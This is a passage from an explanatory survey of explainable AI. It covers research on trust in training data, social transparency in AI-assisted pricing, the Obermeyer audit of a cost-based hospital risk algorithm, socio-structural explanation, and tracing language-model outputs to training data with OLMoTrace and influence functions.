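Researchers led by Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar have run larger controlled experiments on what people infer from training data. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) varied the apparent quality of the data's labels and whether the system's predictions showed racial bias. The 430 participants found well-labelled data more credible and trusted the system more, but good labels didn't have this benefit when participants saw the system make biased predictions. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, biased performance reduced people's trust in the system but not their wish to use it.

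In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024) found that participants expected a system to be fairer and trusted it more when they saw signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled the data. The researchers attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people take diversity as a sign that the system represents everyone. The shortcut is often reasonable, but it would mislead someone about the admissions model trained on equal numbers of men and women.

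Chen, Jang and Sundar tested a similar problem in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), using a system that recognises emotions from faces. In one version, all the unhappy faces in the training data were Black. A model trained on such data could learn to associate Black faces with unhappiness. A chart showing only race might not reveal the problem, because the dataset could have equal numbers of Black and white faces.

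People mostly didn't infer racial bias from the training data. They relied on how the system performed, for instance when it failed to classify the expressions of people from minority groups. Black participants were more likely to suspect a problem, especially when the unhappy faces were all Black.

These findings are less encouraging than Anik and Bunt's interviews, in which 12 people said that the demographic information gave them a clear picture of potential biases. Those explanations made the flaws easy to find, with charts of uneven groups and a list of known issues. When nobody points out the problem, most people seem to need to see the system make mistakes before they notice it. A defendant or a rejected student usually sees only their own decision, and can't tell from it whether the system makes more mistakes about people like them.

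## Showing colleagues' past decisions beside an AI recommendation

Staff who work with an AI system every day, unlike most of the people it assesses, can learn about its mistakes from colleagues who have seen many of its other outputs and know how some turned out. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) proposed displaying this knowledge next to each new recommendation. Their approach, which they call *social transparency*, adds information about the context of use without changing the model.

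The idea developed in four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. They sketched screens for AI tools in sales, hiring, healthcare and cybersecurity, and discussed what they would want to know about a tool's other users. Their suggestions can be summarized as four elements: *who* did *what* with the AI's recommendation, *when*, and *why*.

### A price for Scout Inc.

The researchers then interviewed 29 people from six companies about a mock-up. Eight were sellers (the paper's list of participants has nine), and most of the others worked on AI tools for cybersecurity or healthcare. Each played a salesperson who had to offer a client, Scout Inc., a price for some software. The interviewer revealed the screen in stages:

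1. The AI recommended a price of $100, with an output explanation that listed features such as the cost price and the sales quota.
2. A summary gave the number of colleagues who had received this recommendation and the number who had sold at that price. Most had rejected it.
3. Three records described earlier sales. Each had a colleague's name, picture and job title, whether they accepted the AI's price, whether the sale went through, the date, and a comment with their reasons. In one of them a director called Jess had sold below cost to keep a customer during the pandemic.

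Participants named a price and rated their confidence after the first stage and again at the end:

| | AI's price and explanation only | With colleagues' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Spread of prices (standard deviation) | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Mean confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Twenty-six of the 29 people lowered their price, and 24 became more confident. Ehsan and colleagues think the extra information made people price more cautiously, but say they didn't design the study to measure effects.

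The sale was invented and had no right price, so nobody can say whether $73.80 was better than $110.70. There was also no comparison group, and the summary and Jess's discount both pointed towards a lower price. The fall in the spread is harder to interpret, because prices would bunch together whether people had learned something useful or were copying Jess. Participants often said that a director's discount gave them permission to do the same.

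### What each element contributed

Participants ranked the four elements by importance, with 1 as the highest rank:

| Element | What they used it for | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| What | Judging the AI's track record and deciding whether to read further | 1.90 |
| Why | Finding factors the model lacks and learning what the company accepts | 1.97 |
| Who | Deciding how much weight to give a decision, and finding someone to ask | 3.03 |
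| When | Checking whether a decision is still relevant | 3.10 |

The order stayed the same when they imagined the idea in their own jobs.

The comments supplied what participants called "crew knowledge", the informal know-how that colleagues share. A seller might know about a client's loyalties or an internal project that is using up the client's budget, and a pricing model is unlikely to have either in its data. One seller said he could use his company's real pricing tool only because other sellers gave him the background. Some participants ended up trusting the AI less and themselves more.

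Seeing colleagues' past decisions appealed to participants partly because it could spread the blame. Most had to use AI at work, and overruling it could mean writing reports and waiting for a manual review. A security analyst said that knowing even one colleague had done something similar "distributes the risk". This makes it easier to reject a recommendation, whether it is good or bad.

Records of outcomes can also mislead. If a colleague sold at $70, the record doesn't show whether the client would have paid $100. A run of successful discounts could make the AI's prices look too high even if they were right.

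### Privacy, copying, overload and effort

Participants worried about exposing their past performance to the whole organisation. One warned that a company prone to monitoring its staff would use the records for surveillance. Some suggested showing job titles instead of names, or only totals, but then a reader who wanted more detail about a decision wouldn't know whom to ask.

Participants expected people to follow the majority, a senior colleague or a friend. A human resources manager thought this would do more harm in hiring than in sales. Showing job titles makes the problem worse, although participants wanted them to help judge whose opinion to trust.

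The mock-up had only three records, and participants doubted they could find the relevant ones if there were many more. Suggestions included summarizing the records and showing them only on request. Writing the comments is also a burden, because it takes work from one person to benefit another. A designer of cancer-care tools said that doctors don't have time to give a system feedback, and that the system can fail without it.

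Ehsan et al. add that developers update models. A colleague's reasons for rejecting last year's recommendations may not apply to this year's version, so the tool has to flag the difference.

### Whether this explains the AI's price

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that showing colleagues' past decisions is a real form of explanation. They define an explanation as an answer to a why-question. An AI system in use nearly always consists of people and a model working together, so an account of the model alone leaves out the people. In their version of the scenario, a seller called Aziz checks the features behind the AI's price, offers that price, and loses the client. The features don't explain why the bid failed, but a budget crisis at the client might.

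The opposing view is that colleagues' decisions are useful evidence about when to rely on an output but don't explain why the model gave it. If someone replaced every comment on the screen, the model would still recommend $100. A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal, by contrast, cites a missed payment because the model would have approved the loan without it. Social transparency works with any model, however opaque, which Ehsan and Riedl count as an advantage. But colleagues' records could be identical for two different models that made the same recommendations, so the records can't explain how either model arrived at its price.

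Much of this disagreement disappears once the question is specific. The records don't explain why the model recommended $100, but Jess's discount may be most of the reason the seller offered $74, which was a joint decision. A list of the model's features would be a poor explanation of a price that the seller chose by ignoring the model. For application 48, a "why" comment could supply the officer's reasons, which were missing from the recorded provenance.

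The workshops started from another question, "why should I accept or trust the recommendation?" Answering it takes a good reason to act, which doesn't have to explain what caused the recommendation. If loan officers at the invented bank see that colleagues overrode many refusals based on a single missed payment, and that nearly all those borrowers repaid, they have a good reason to consider overriding the next such refusal. They don't learn from this how much the formula subtracts for a missed payment, or why.

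So social transparency can explain the joint decision but not the model's output. The 2021 paper draws a similar distinction, suggesting that it may be best to separate the technical part of an explanation, which covers how the AI reached its output, from the social part, which supports the output or cautions against it.

A comment about the pandemic is a partial exception, because it could help explain why the model recommended $100 and not less if the model had no data on the pandemic. But the comment only raises the possibility that this data was missing, and someone would have to examine the model's inputs and training data to confirm it.

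Even as an explanation of the joint decision, a comment is only a person's own account of their reasons. One of the security analysts said that "people are black boxes too". For example, a seller who cut the price to meet a quota may write that the relationship with the client mattered most.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) objects more broadly that human-centred reforms probably can't repair the basic flaws of XAI, and that the field should shift towards making AI systems more reliable. More reliable models would help, but a seller would still sometimes know things about a client that aren't in any model's data, and colleagues would still benefit from hearing about them.

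### From a mock-up to working systems

All the evidence in the 2021 paper comes from workshops and interviews about mock-ups. Ehsan and Riedl later overstate this evidence when they describe the study as finding that social transparency helped people calibrate their trust and enabled better collective action in organisations. The participants worked with real AI systems, but they only looked at this one on a screen, and no organisation took any action as a result.

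The one account of a real deployment is in The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, where Ehsan describes a company whose AI tool helped security analysts find network ports that people had forgotten to close. The tool was accurate and explained its decisions, but hardly anyone used it. The analysts thought it unfair that they would take the blame for its mistakes while the AI would face no consequences. Ehsan writes that engagement "shot through the roof" after the team added a version of social transparency.

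The essay includes no figures, and its author designed the change. The analysts had also taken part in interviews and design sessions, which may have made them more willing to use the tool. Using the tool more also does not mean that they made better decisions.

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem at a large technology company. The company spent $5 million on a pricing tool that was 90% accurate and showed the top three features and a confidence level with each price. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful, or about one seller in 500. This is good evidence that accuracy and an explanation of the output aren't enough to win people over, but it doesn't show that records of colleagues' decisions would do so.

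### A second opinion on film reviews

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports the closest controlled test. In its first experiment, 428 online workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. All of them saw an AI model's prediction for each review, and 15 of the 20 predictions were correct. Three of the four groups of workers also saw another worker's judgement of each review.

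People who saw another worker's second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. They relied on the AI less when the other worker disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right, but they didn't rely on it more than usual when the other worker agreed.

A second experiment, with 516 people, produced much the same pattern. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was lower than in the group without them.

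A third experiment had 336 participants in three groups, two of which could request second opinions. Some of the people who requested them accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only where the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. These people had chosen to ask, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

This was an unfavourable test of social transparency because people saw only *what* a worker they didn't know had decided, not why, when or with what result. Some of these workers were also poor judges, and experienced colleagues should do better. One set agreed with the AI on only 6 of the 20 reviews (30%). These workers were right about at most 11 reviews, and reaching 11 would require the AI to have been right about all 6 and wrong about 5 of the other 14.

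Still, the experiments show that disagreement can make people more sceptical without making them better at spotting mistakes. The sales interviews can't rule out the same effect, because nobody knew which prices were mistakes. Participants ranked reasons almost level with outcomes, and reasons might help people tell good objections from bad ones. To test this, researchers could show the comments to only some people, use tasks with known answers, and include cases in which the colleagues are wrong.

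### Context for loan applicants

Social transparency is mainly for staff, and a refused applicant would not normally see the comments. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) studied context from the applicant's side, but used the term to mean the local economy and the applicant's circumstances. Seven people, recruited from neighbours and an extended circle of friends, made up loan applications and submitted them to an AI system. The system responded with no explanation, a list of important features, a contextual explanation, or answers to their questions.

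Sunny concludes from interviews that contextual explanations are critical for trust, but the quoted remarks support this only weakly. A retired participant said they "would just talk to someone at the Bank", which is a request for a person, not a longer explanation. Several other complaints were about an 85% accuracy score that participants didn't know how to judge. A language model generated the contextual information, so a statement about the local economy might have had nothing to do with the decision. Sunny warns against generalising from the study.

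A follow-up, Sunny's *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), gave each of 15 people one of the same four types. Average trust, on a five-point scale, was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with features, 3.87 with context and 4.22 when people could ask questions. With about four people per type, the gap between features and context could easily be chance. Everyone also used a deliberately flawed version of the system that was about 65% accurate instead of 90%. They accepted it more readily if they could follow or challenge its reasoning, which is worrying if the aim is to help applicants notice a bad system.

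## A hospital algorithm that mistook low spending for good health

Context can matter even when a model's predictions are accurate and its records contain no errors. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so they use algorithms to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, these algorithms cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

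### The audit

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically picked out patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

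Most outside researchers can see only a commercial algorithm's outputs. This team also had its inputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records, so they could check whether the score was *calibrated* across races. A score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here E stands for the average. A score can be calibrated for one outcome and badly off for another, as this one was:

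| Patients with the same risk score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly medical costs, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly medical costs, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Simple averages would have been misleading, because Black patients in the sample cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540) but also had more active conditions (1.9 against 1.2).

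To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Two patients with four illnesses each

An invented example shows why an output explanation would miss this fault. Suppose a model predicts next year's costs with this formula:

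predicted cost = $1,500 × chronic conditions + $500 × specialist visits last year

The hospital enrols anyone with a predicted cost of $10,000 or more. Two patients have the same four conditions, but one lives near the clinic and the other has no car.

| | Conditions | Visits | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Enrolled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives near the clinic | 4 | 8 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
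| Has no car | 4 | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | No |

Both predictions are exactly right. A feature attribution would correctly assign the whole $2,000 difference to the four missing visits. An accurate counterfactual would be that the patient without a car would have got into the programme, and received extra care, if they had already had four more visits.

If patients without cars always make one visit per condition, they need five conditions to reach $10,000 ($7,500 + $2,500), while patients near the clinic, who make two visits per condition, need only four. Accurate cost predictions can therefore produce a gap in illness much like the one in the audit.

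Feature attribution divides a prediction among its inputs, so it can't show that the developers should have chosen to predict something else. The full formula is a complete global explanation, but it looks sensible because sicker people who see more specialists do cost more. Checking the patient's records wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the patient really made only four visits.

The hospital's finance department could properly use the same formula to plan next year's budget. The problem arises when the hospital treats predicted cost as a measure of need. To see the problem, one has to know both the label (part of training provenance) and what the hospital does with the score (part of the context of use).

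### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, and changed only what the models predicted. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| What the model predicted | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
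| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients, which would matter to a hospital that mainly wanted to save money. The paper calls predicting cost a reasonable choice, because the programme is partly meant to reduce spending. But it notes that such programmes don't reduce costs overall, and work mainly by preventing emergencies.

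The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The hospital's doctors had done much less to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores. The paper says doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83), so they may have corrected none of it. Showing doctors their colleagues' past decisions might only have made the pattern look normal.

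### Mary's A and Lisa's job

In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that a case like this needs a socio-structural explanation, one based on the institutions, rules, habits and resources that give people some options and deny them others. They point out that the usual methods would show that cost mattered to the algorithm but not why relying on it hurt Black patients. They attribute the lower spending on Black patients to unequal access to care and a history of exclusion, and say the algorithm turned it into lower estimates of need.

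The argument relies on an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, which Haslanger (2015) analyses in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her exam is the best, which matters only because the teacher allows a single A. Her exam is also original and thoughtful, but that doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students could have written such an exam. The grading curve is part of the explanation even though it isn't a fact about Mary.

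The hospital's programme also selects patients relative to one another. Only the top 3% of scores qualify automatically, so whether a patient gets in that way depends on how much everyone else is likely to cost. This would be true whatever the algorithm predicted, so it doesn't explain the racial gap. To explain the gap, we need to know why equally ill people cost different amounts.

Haslanger distinguishes three kinds of answer to the similar question of why women remain economically worse off than men. A *biologistic* explanation appeals to innate differences in ability. An *individualistic* one appeals to preferences, such as more women choosing to spend time with their children. A *structural* one appeals to women's position in an economic system that keeps reproducing the disadvantage.

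Haslanger illustrates the last with Lisa and Larry, a couple with equal qualifications who have a baby and can't afford childcare. Women where they live earn 75% of what men earn on average, so it makes sense for Lisa rather than Larry to cut back on work. Employers see many women do the same, expect less commitment from women and offer them worse jobs, which preserves the pay gap. Lisa makes a choice, but her preferences alone don't explain why so many women in her position make the same one.

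The same three kinds of explanation could account for the hospital's spending gap. Black patients may need less treatment, they may choose to see doctors less often, or obstacles such as transport, working hours and discrimination may reduce the care they get. The audit is strong evidence against the first explanation, because Black patients had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients with the same costs.

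It doesn't show which of the other two is right. Obermeyer and colleagues take the likely causes from earlier research, including a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. This supports a structural answer, since the patients' choices depended on which doctor the health system offered them. But the audit didn't measure how much each cause contributed to the $1,801, so the social part of the explanation has the least direct evidence.

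### Why developers chose the rule

A year before the audit came out, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that to judge a model's rules, we have to describe them and also ask why they are the rules. People usually skip this question and rely on intuition to decide whether a rule is acceptable.

Explaining a model's features is sometimes enough to expose a fault. In a well-known case that Selbst and Barocas discuss, a model for pneumonia patients had learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something is wrong. Asthma patients had in fact done better because they came to hospital sooner and got faster, more intensive treatment.

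By contrast, the hospital algorithm's rules were intuitive, which made the fault harder to find. For example, anyone would expect people with more specialist visits to cost more.

Selbst and Barocas want developers to document what they chose to predict, which data and features they used, which alternatives they rejected, and what constraints they faced. A lender that wants to avoid losses might predict the chance of default, while one that wants to maximise profit might predict the profit from each applicant. How an organisation uses the model also matters, because a predatory lender could use an ordinary prediction of default to find people in neglected areas who would accept excessive interest rates. The documents could be public or stay private until a regulator or court asks for them.

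They also imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and turns down more Black applicants. Without documentation, the engineer can say only that the data predict default. If her team had documented its work, she might be able to show that they tested the model with and without the social media data and that including it reduced the racial gap.

Documentation would have shown that the hospital algorithm predicted cost, but a reviewer might well have approved of that. Insurance claims measure costs well and are easy to obtain. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how accurately they did it. A chart of the patients' race wouldn't have exposed the problem either, although that kind of information most influenced people who read about training data in Anik and Bunt's study. A record of rejected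 alternatives would have been more useful. If the developers had considered predicting illness, a reviewer could have asked which patients each version would select, a comparison Obermeyer and colleagues later made.

### Social theory or a statistical audit

A statistical audit found the fault, and Smart and Kasirzadeh, writing about it five years later, rely on the audit's figures. Neither the audit nor the repair depended on a theory of society. Changing the label would have helped whether Black patients cost less because of transport, distrust or something else.

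But the researchers had to decide what the audit would compare. If they had only checked predicted costs against actual costs, the algorithm would have passed. Comparing illness between Black and white patients makes sense if one suspects that spending on patients with the same need can differ by race. According to the paper, researchers had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients with the same need. Anyone who knew this, and knew that the algorithm predicted cost, could have guessed the direction of the bias, though not its size.

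The social explanation is also a reason to check whether the records miss some of Black patients' illnesses. A chronic condition appears in a patient's records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients cost less because they have trouble getting to a doctor, some of their illnesses may be missing, and a model that predicts recorded conditions will still underestimate their needs. The 84% reduction can't rule this out, because it is also based on recorded conditions. The concern would be smaller if Black patients saw doctors just as often but received cheaper treatment.

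Smart and Kasirzadeh claim more than this, namely that socio-structural explanations help people address the fundamental causes of a model's outputs. Their example is an invented hiring model that penalises career gaps, which are more common among women because women do more of the childcare. They suggest four remedies:

- limit the credit for continuous experience
- add a feature that rewards varied careers
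- add training examples of successful executives with career gaps
- have a person review candidates who rank low because of a gap

These are reasonable ideas, and the fact that many gaps are due to childcare is a good reason not to treat them as a lack of ability. But none of the four remedies changes who looks after the children, since three change the model or its data and the fourth changes the company's procedure.

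### One patient or the whole pattern

The hospital algorithm didn't use race, so two patients with identical claims would get the same score. The $1,801 is an average difference between groups, so it can't by itself explain why a particular Black patient scored low. That patient may live next to a clinic and have had all the care they needed. *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) raises a similar difficulty, which is that statistical explanations describe groups, and it is hard to say why they should justify a decision about one person.

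Social structure can still explain a single case if there is evidence about that case. In *What is social structural explanation?*, Ross (2023) discusses Jason, a factory worker who loses his job after the city cancels the only bus that gets him there on time. Ross counts a social structure as a cause if changing it would change the outcome. Jason would have kept his job if the bus had kept running, so the cancelled route explains why he lost it.

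The same test works for the invented patient without a car. If a bus to the clinic would have meant eight visits instead of four, the predicted cost would have been $10,000 and the patient would have got into the programme. The lack of a bus then explains this patient's result, but not the result of a patient who lives across the street from the clinic.

But the choice of label affects everyone's score. If the developers had trained the algorithm to predict chronic conditions, the two invented patients would have had the same score. The hospital could therefore truthfully tell any patient that the score estimates how much their care will cost and doesn't directly measure how ill they are. This one-sentence explanation requires no sociology and is probably the most useful thing a rejected patient could learn.

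### Which question to answer, and where to stop

Kasirzadeh takes a pluralist view, in which different explanations of a decision answer different questions and don't compete. When an algorithm rejects a job applicant called Nora, she might ask which of her features caused the rejection, what the developers optimised the model for, or why data about other people affected her result. The patient without a car could ask at least five questions:

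| Question | Answer | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why was my predicted cost $8,000 and not $10,000? | You made four specialist visits instead of eight | Output explanation |
| How does the hospital know how often I went? | From last year's insurance claims | Decision provenance |
| Why do visits count at all? | The developers trained the model to predict costs, and visits cost money | Training provenance |
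| Why does a low predicted cost keep me out? | The hospital treats cost as a measure of need | Context of use |
| Why do I cost less than someone just as ill? | You have no easy way to get to the clinic | Socio-structural explanation |

On this view, the feature attribution correctly answered the first question. Not every decision needs all five answers. Kasirzadeh thinks fuller explanations may be pointless when little is at stake, and Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that socio-structural ones aren't always useful.

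However, pluralism doesn't settle who chooses the question. A patient who asks "why wasn't I selected?" could mean any of the five, and the hospital can pick the one that is easiest or least embarrassing to answer. Kasirzadeh warns that if companies only have to provide simple explanations, they may be able to hide the main reason for a decision.

We could also extend the table indefinitely by asking why there is no bus, or why the patient lives so far from the clinic. The answers might lead to the city's budget, then to housing policy, and then to discrimination several generations ago. Haslanger welcomes such questions. If we explain that a man stood up because he is the Queen's subject and etiquette requires it, we can then ask why standing is polite, and why there are queens at all. But an explanation that includes everything is useless, as Räz pointed out about the full history behind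 an output.

Ross's test excludes facts that make no difference. Jason also belongs to a family, a church and the population of the Earth, but those memberships don't explain why he lost his job. However, the test doesn't limit how far back an explanation can go. A different housing policy fifty years ago might also have got the patient to the clinic, so housing policy passes the test.

Ross values causal explanations partly because they show what to change, which suggests that an explanation can stop at a cause the person asking can do something about. For the manufacturer, that cause is the label. The hospital should look further back, because it could run a shuttle bus, and a legislature might have reason to look at housing. An organisation could abuse this rule by claiming that everything beyond the model is outside its control. But a patient who knows that the score predicts cost can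 already ask their doctor to look at their health instead.

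## Tracing a language model's words to its training text

The developers of the hospital algorithm could have described the choice that caused its fault in one sentence, but nobody could describe a language model's training so briefly. The model learns from billions of documents to write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A datasheet can describe these documents as a whole, but it will be the same for every answer the model gives. Someone who asks why the model wrote a particular sentence may want to know which documents that sentence came from.

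Researchers have two main ways to try to trace a language model's output to its training data. They can search the data for the same or similar words, or they can estimate how the output would differ if a document had been left out of training. Searching takes much less computation, but the estimate is closer to what people usually mean when they ask where an output "came from".

### Searching 4.6 trillion tokens

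Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the first system that searches a language model's entire training data for the words of an answer while the user waits. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data it trains them on. For one of these models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data consist of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Once the model has written an answer, OLMoTrace goes through five steps:

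1. It finds every *maximal matching span*, a stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer stretch that also does. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or a line, and it can't start or stop in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the spans that are long and unusual. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data and picks the spans with the smallest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens, so 23 spans for an answer of 458 tokens.
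3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span. If more than ten contain the span, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans into a single highlight, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. Stronger colours mark the documents and highlights that best fit the user's question and the model's answer.

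The first step is the hard one because an answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, and a simple program would have to search trillions of tokens for each of them. OLMoTrace avoids this with an index that the researchers prepare in advance. The index lists every *suffix* of the training text, meaning everything from a given token to the end, in sorted order like the entries in a dictionary.

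Suppose the training data were just two short texts, "the bank refused the offer" and "she refused the loan". Together they have nine suffixes:

| Position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 1 | bank refused the offer |
| 2 | loan |
| 3 | offer |
| 4 | refused the loan |
| 5 | refused the offer |
| 6 | she refused the loan |
| 7 | the bank refused the offer |
| 8 | the loan |
| 9 | the offer |

The model now writes "the bank refused the loan", which is in neither text. A search for the whole phrase finds nothing, but it ends where the phrase would belong, between positions 6 and 7. In a sorted list, the entry that shares the most opening words with a phrase is always next to that place, so the program only has to check the two neighbours. Position 6 shares no opening words with the phrase and position 7 shares four, so the longest match from the first word is "the bank refused the". Otherwise, the program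 would have to search for one word, then two words, and so on until it found nothing.

The program does the same from every other word of the answer:

| Starting word | Longest match | Ends at word | Maximal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the) | the bank refused the | 4 | Yes |
| 2 (bank) | bank refused the | 4 | No |
| 3 (refused) | refused the loan | 5 | Yes |
| 4 (the) | the loan | 5 | No |
| 5 (loan) | loan | 5 | No |

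To remove the spans that lie inside longer ones, the program goes down the list and keeps a span only if it ends later than all the spans before it.

In the real index, each search takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the remaining list. The index is split into 12 pieces, and each step reads the disk twice per piece, so each token of the answer needs about 960 disk reads. The program can run many searches at once. On 98 real conversations, with an average response of 458 tokens, the first three steps of tracing a response took an average of 4.46 seconds.

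The small example also shows how a reader could misread the display. If both maximal spans survive the second step, the fourth step merges them into one highlight covering all five words. The reader might then think that the training data contained the whole sentence, but the spans come from different texts, one about a bank that refused an offer and the other about a woman who turned down a loan.

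### What a match can show

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (exactly what the user was probably asking about). A score of 2 means that a document is on the right topic but in a slightly different context, or is too specific. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Counting scores of 2 or higher as relevant, 63% of the first documents were relevant.

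A human expert gave an earlier version 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. GPT-4o gave the same version slightly lower scores, 1.73 and 1.28. The researchers then used GPT-4o's ratings to choose better settings, so GPT-4o's scores for the final version are not an independent test. No human rated that version.

These ratings measure whether a document is on topic, not whether it affected the answer. Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat a retrieved document as a cause of the output, or as evidence or a citation for it. They think documents containing the same words as the output are likely to have influenced it, but they call this a heuristic and don't test it.

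In one of their examples, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and one line of its solution, which works out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears word for word in the training data. The match doesn't show whether the model memorised the line or had learned the general method, because a model that had learned the method would write the same line, as there are only a few usual ways to write it.

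A match proves that the words were in the training data, which could settle a dispute about whether a developer used somebody's text. It can also help users check facts. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found documents with the same words. Users can often follow a link to the original web page to judge its reliability. The page needs the same scrutiny as any other, since false statements also appear word for word in training data.

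Some chatbots look up documents before they answer, and those documents can affect the answer. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished writing, so its results do not affect the answer.

### How the output would change without an example

Unlike a text search, leave-one-out attribution measures causal effects, but it requires retraining the model once for every document, which is infeasible for a large model. The best-known way to estimate the result is with *influence functions*, a method from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

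Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

influence of z = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is the training example.
- θ stands for the parameters of the trained model.
- φ(θ) is whatever we want to explain, such as the model's loss on a particular sentence. The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts something, so a low loss means that the model finds the sentence likely.
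- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the training example.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The small ᵀ turns this list on its side so that it can be multiplied with the rest.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how fast the gradient of the training loss itself changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

From right to left, ∇L(z, θ) is the example's pull on the parameters, H⁻¹ converts that pull into how far the parameters would move, and ∇φ(θ) converts that movement into a change in φ, the quantity we care about. The result is the rate at which φ would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

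A very small model illustrates this. Its only parameter, θ, is also its prediction, and it is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 9. The loss on each number z is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)². Training minimises the average loss, so the best prediction is the mean, 4.

We want to know how the number 9 affects the prediction, so φ(θ) is θ itself and its gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−5) = 5. Each of the three numbers has a weight of ⅓ in the average, so removing the 9 reduces its weight by ⅓. The estimated change is −5 ÷ 3 = −1.67, and the estimated new prediction is 2.33. Actually retraining without the 9 gives the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

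The estimate is wrong because it assumes that every reduction in weight has the same effect as the first tiny one. This table compares the two as the 9 counts for less and less:

| How much the 9 counts | Prediction after retraining | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 3 | 3.17 |
| Not at all | 1.5 | 2.33 |

As the 9 loses weight, the total weight also falls, so each further reduction moves the mean more. The estimate doesn't account for this. With n numbers, the true change is the distance between the mean and the removed number, divided by n − 1, while the estimate divides that distance by n. The difference is big for three numbers but would hardly matter for a million.

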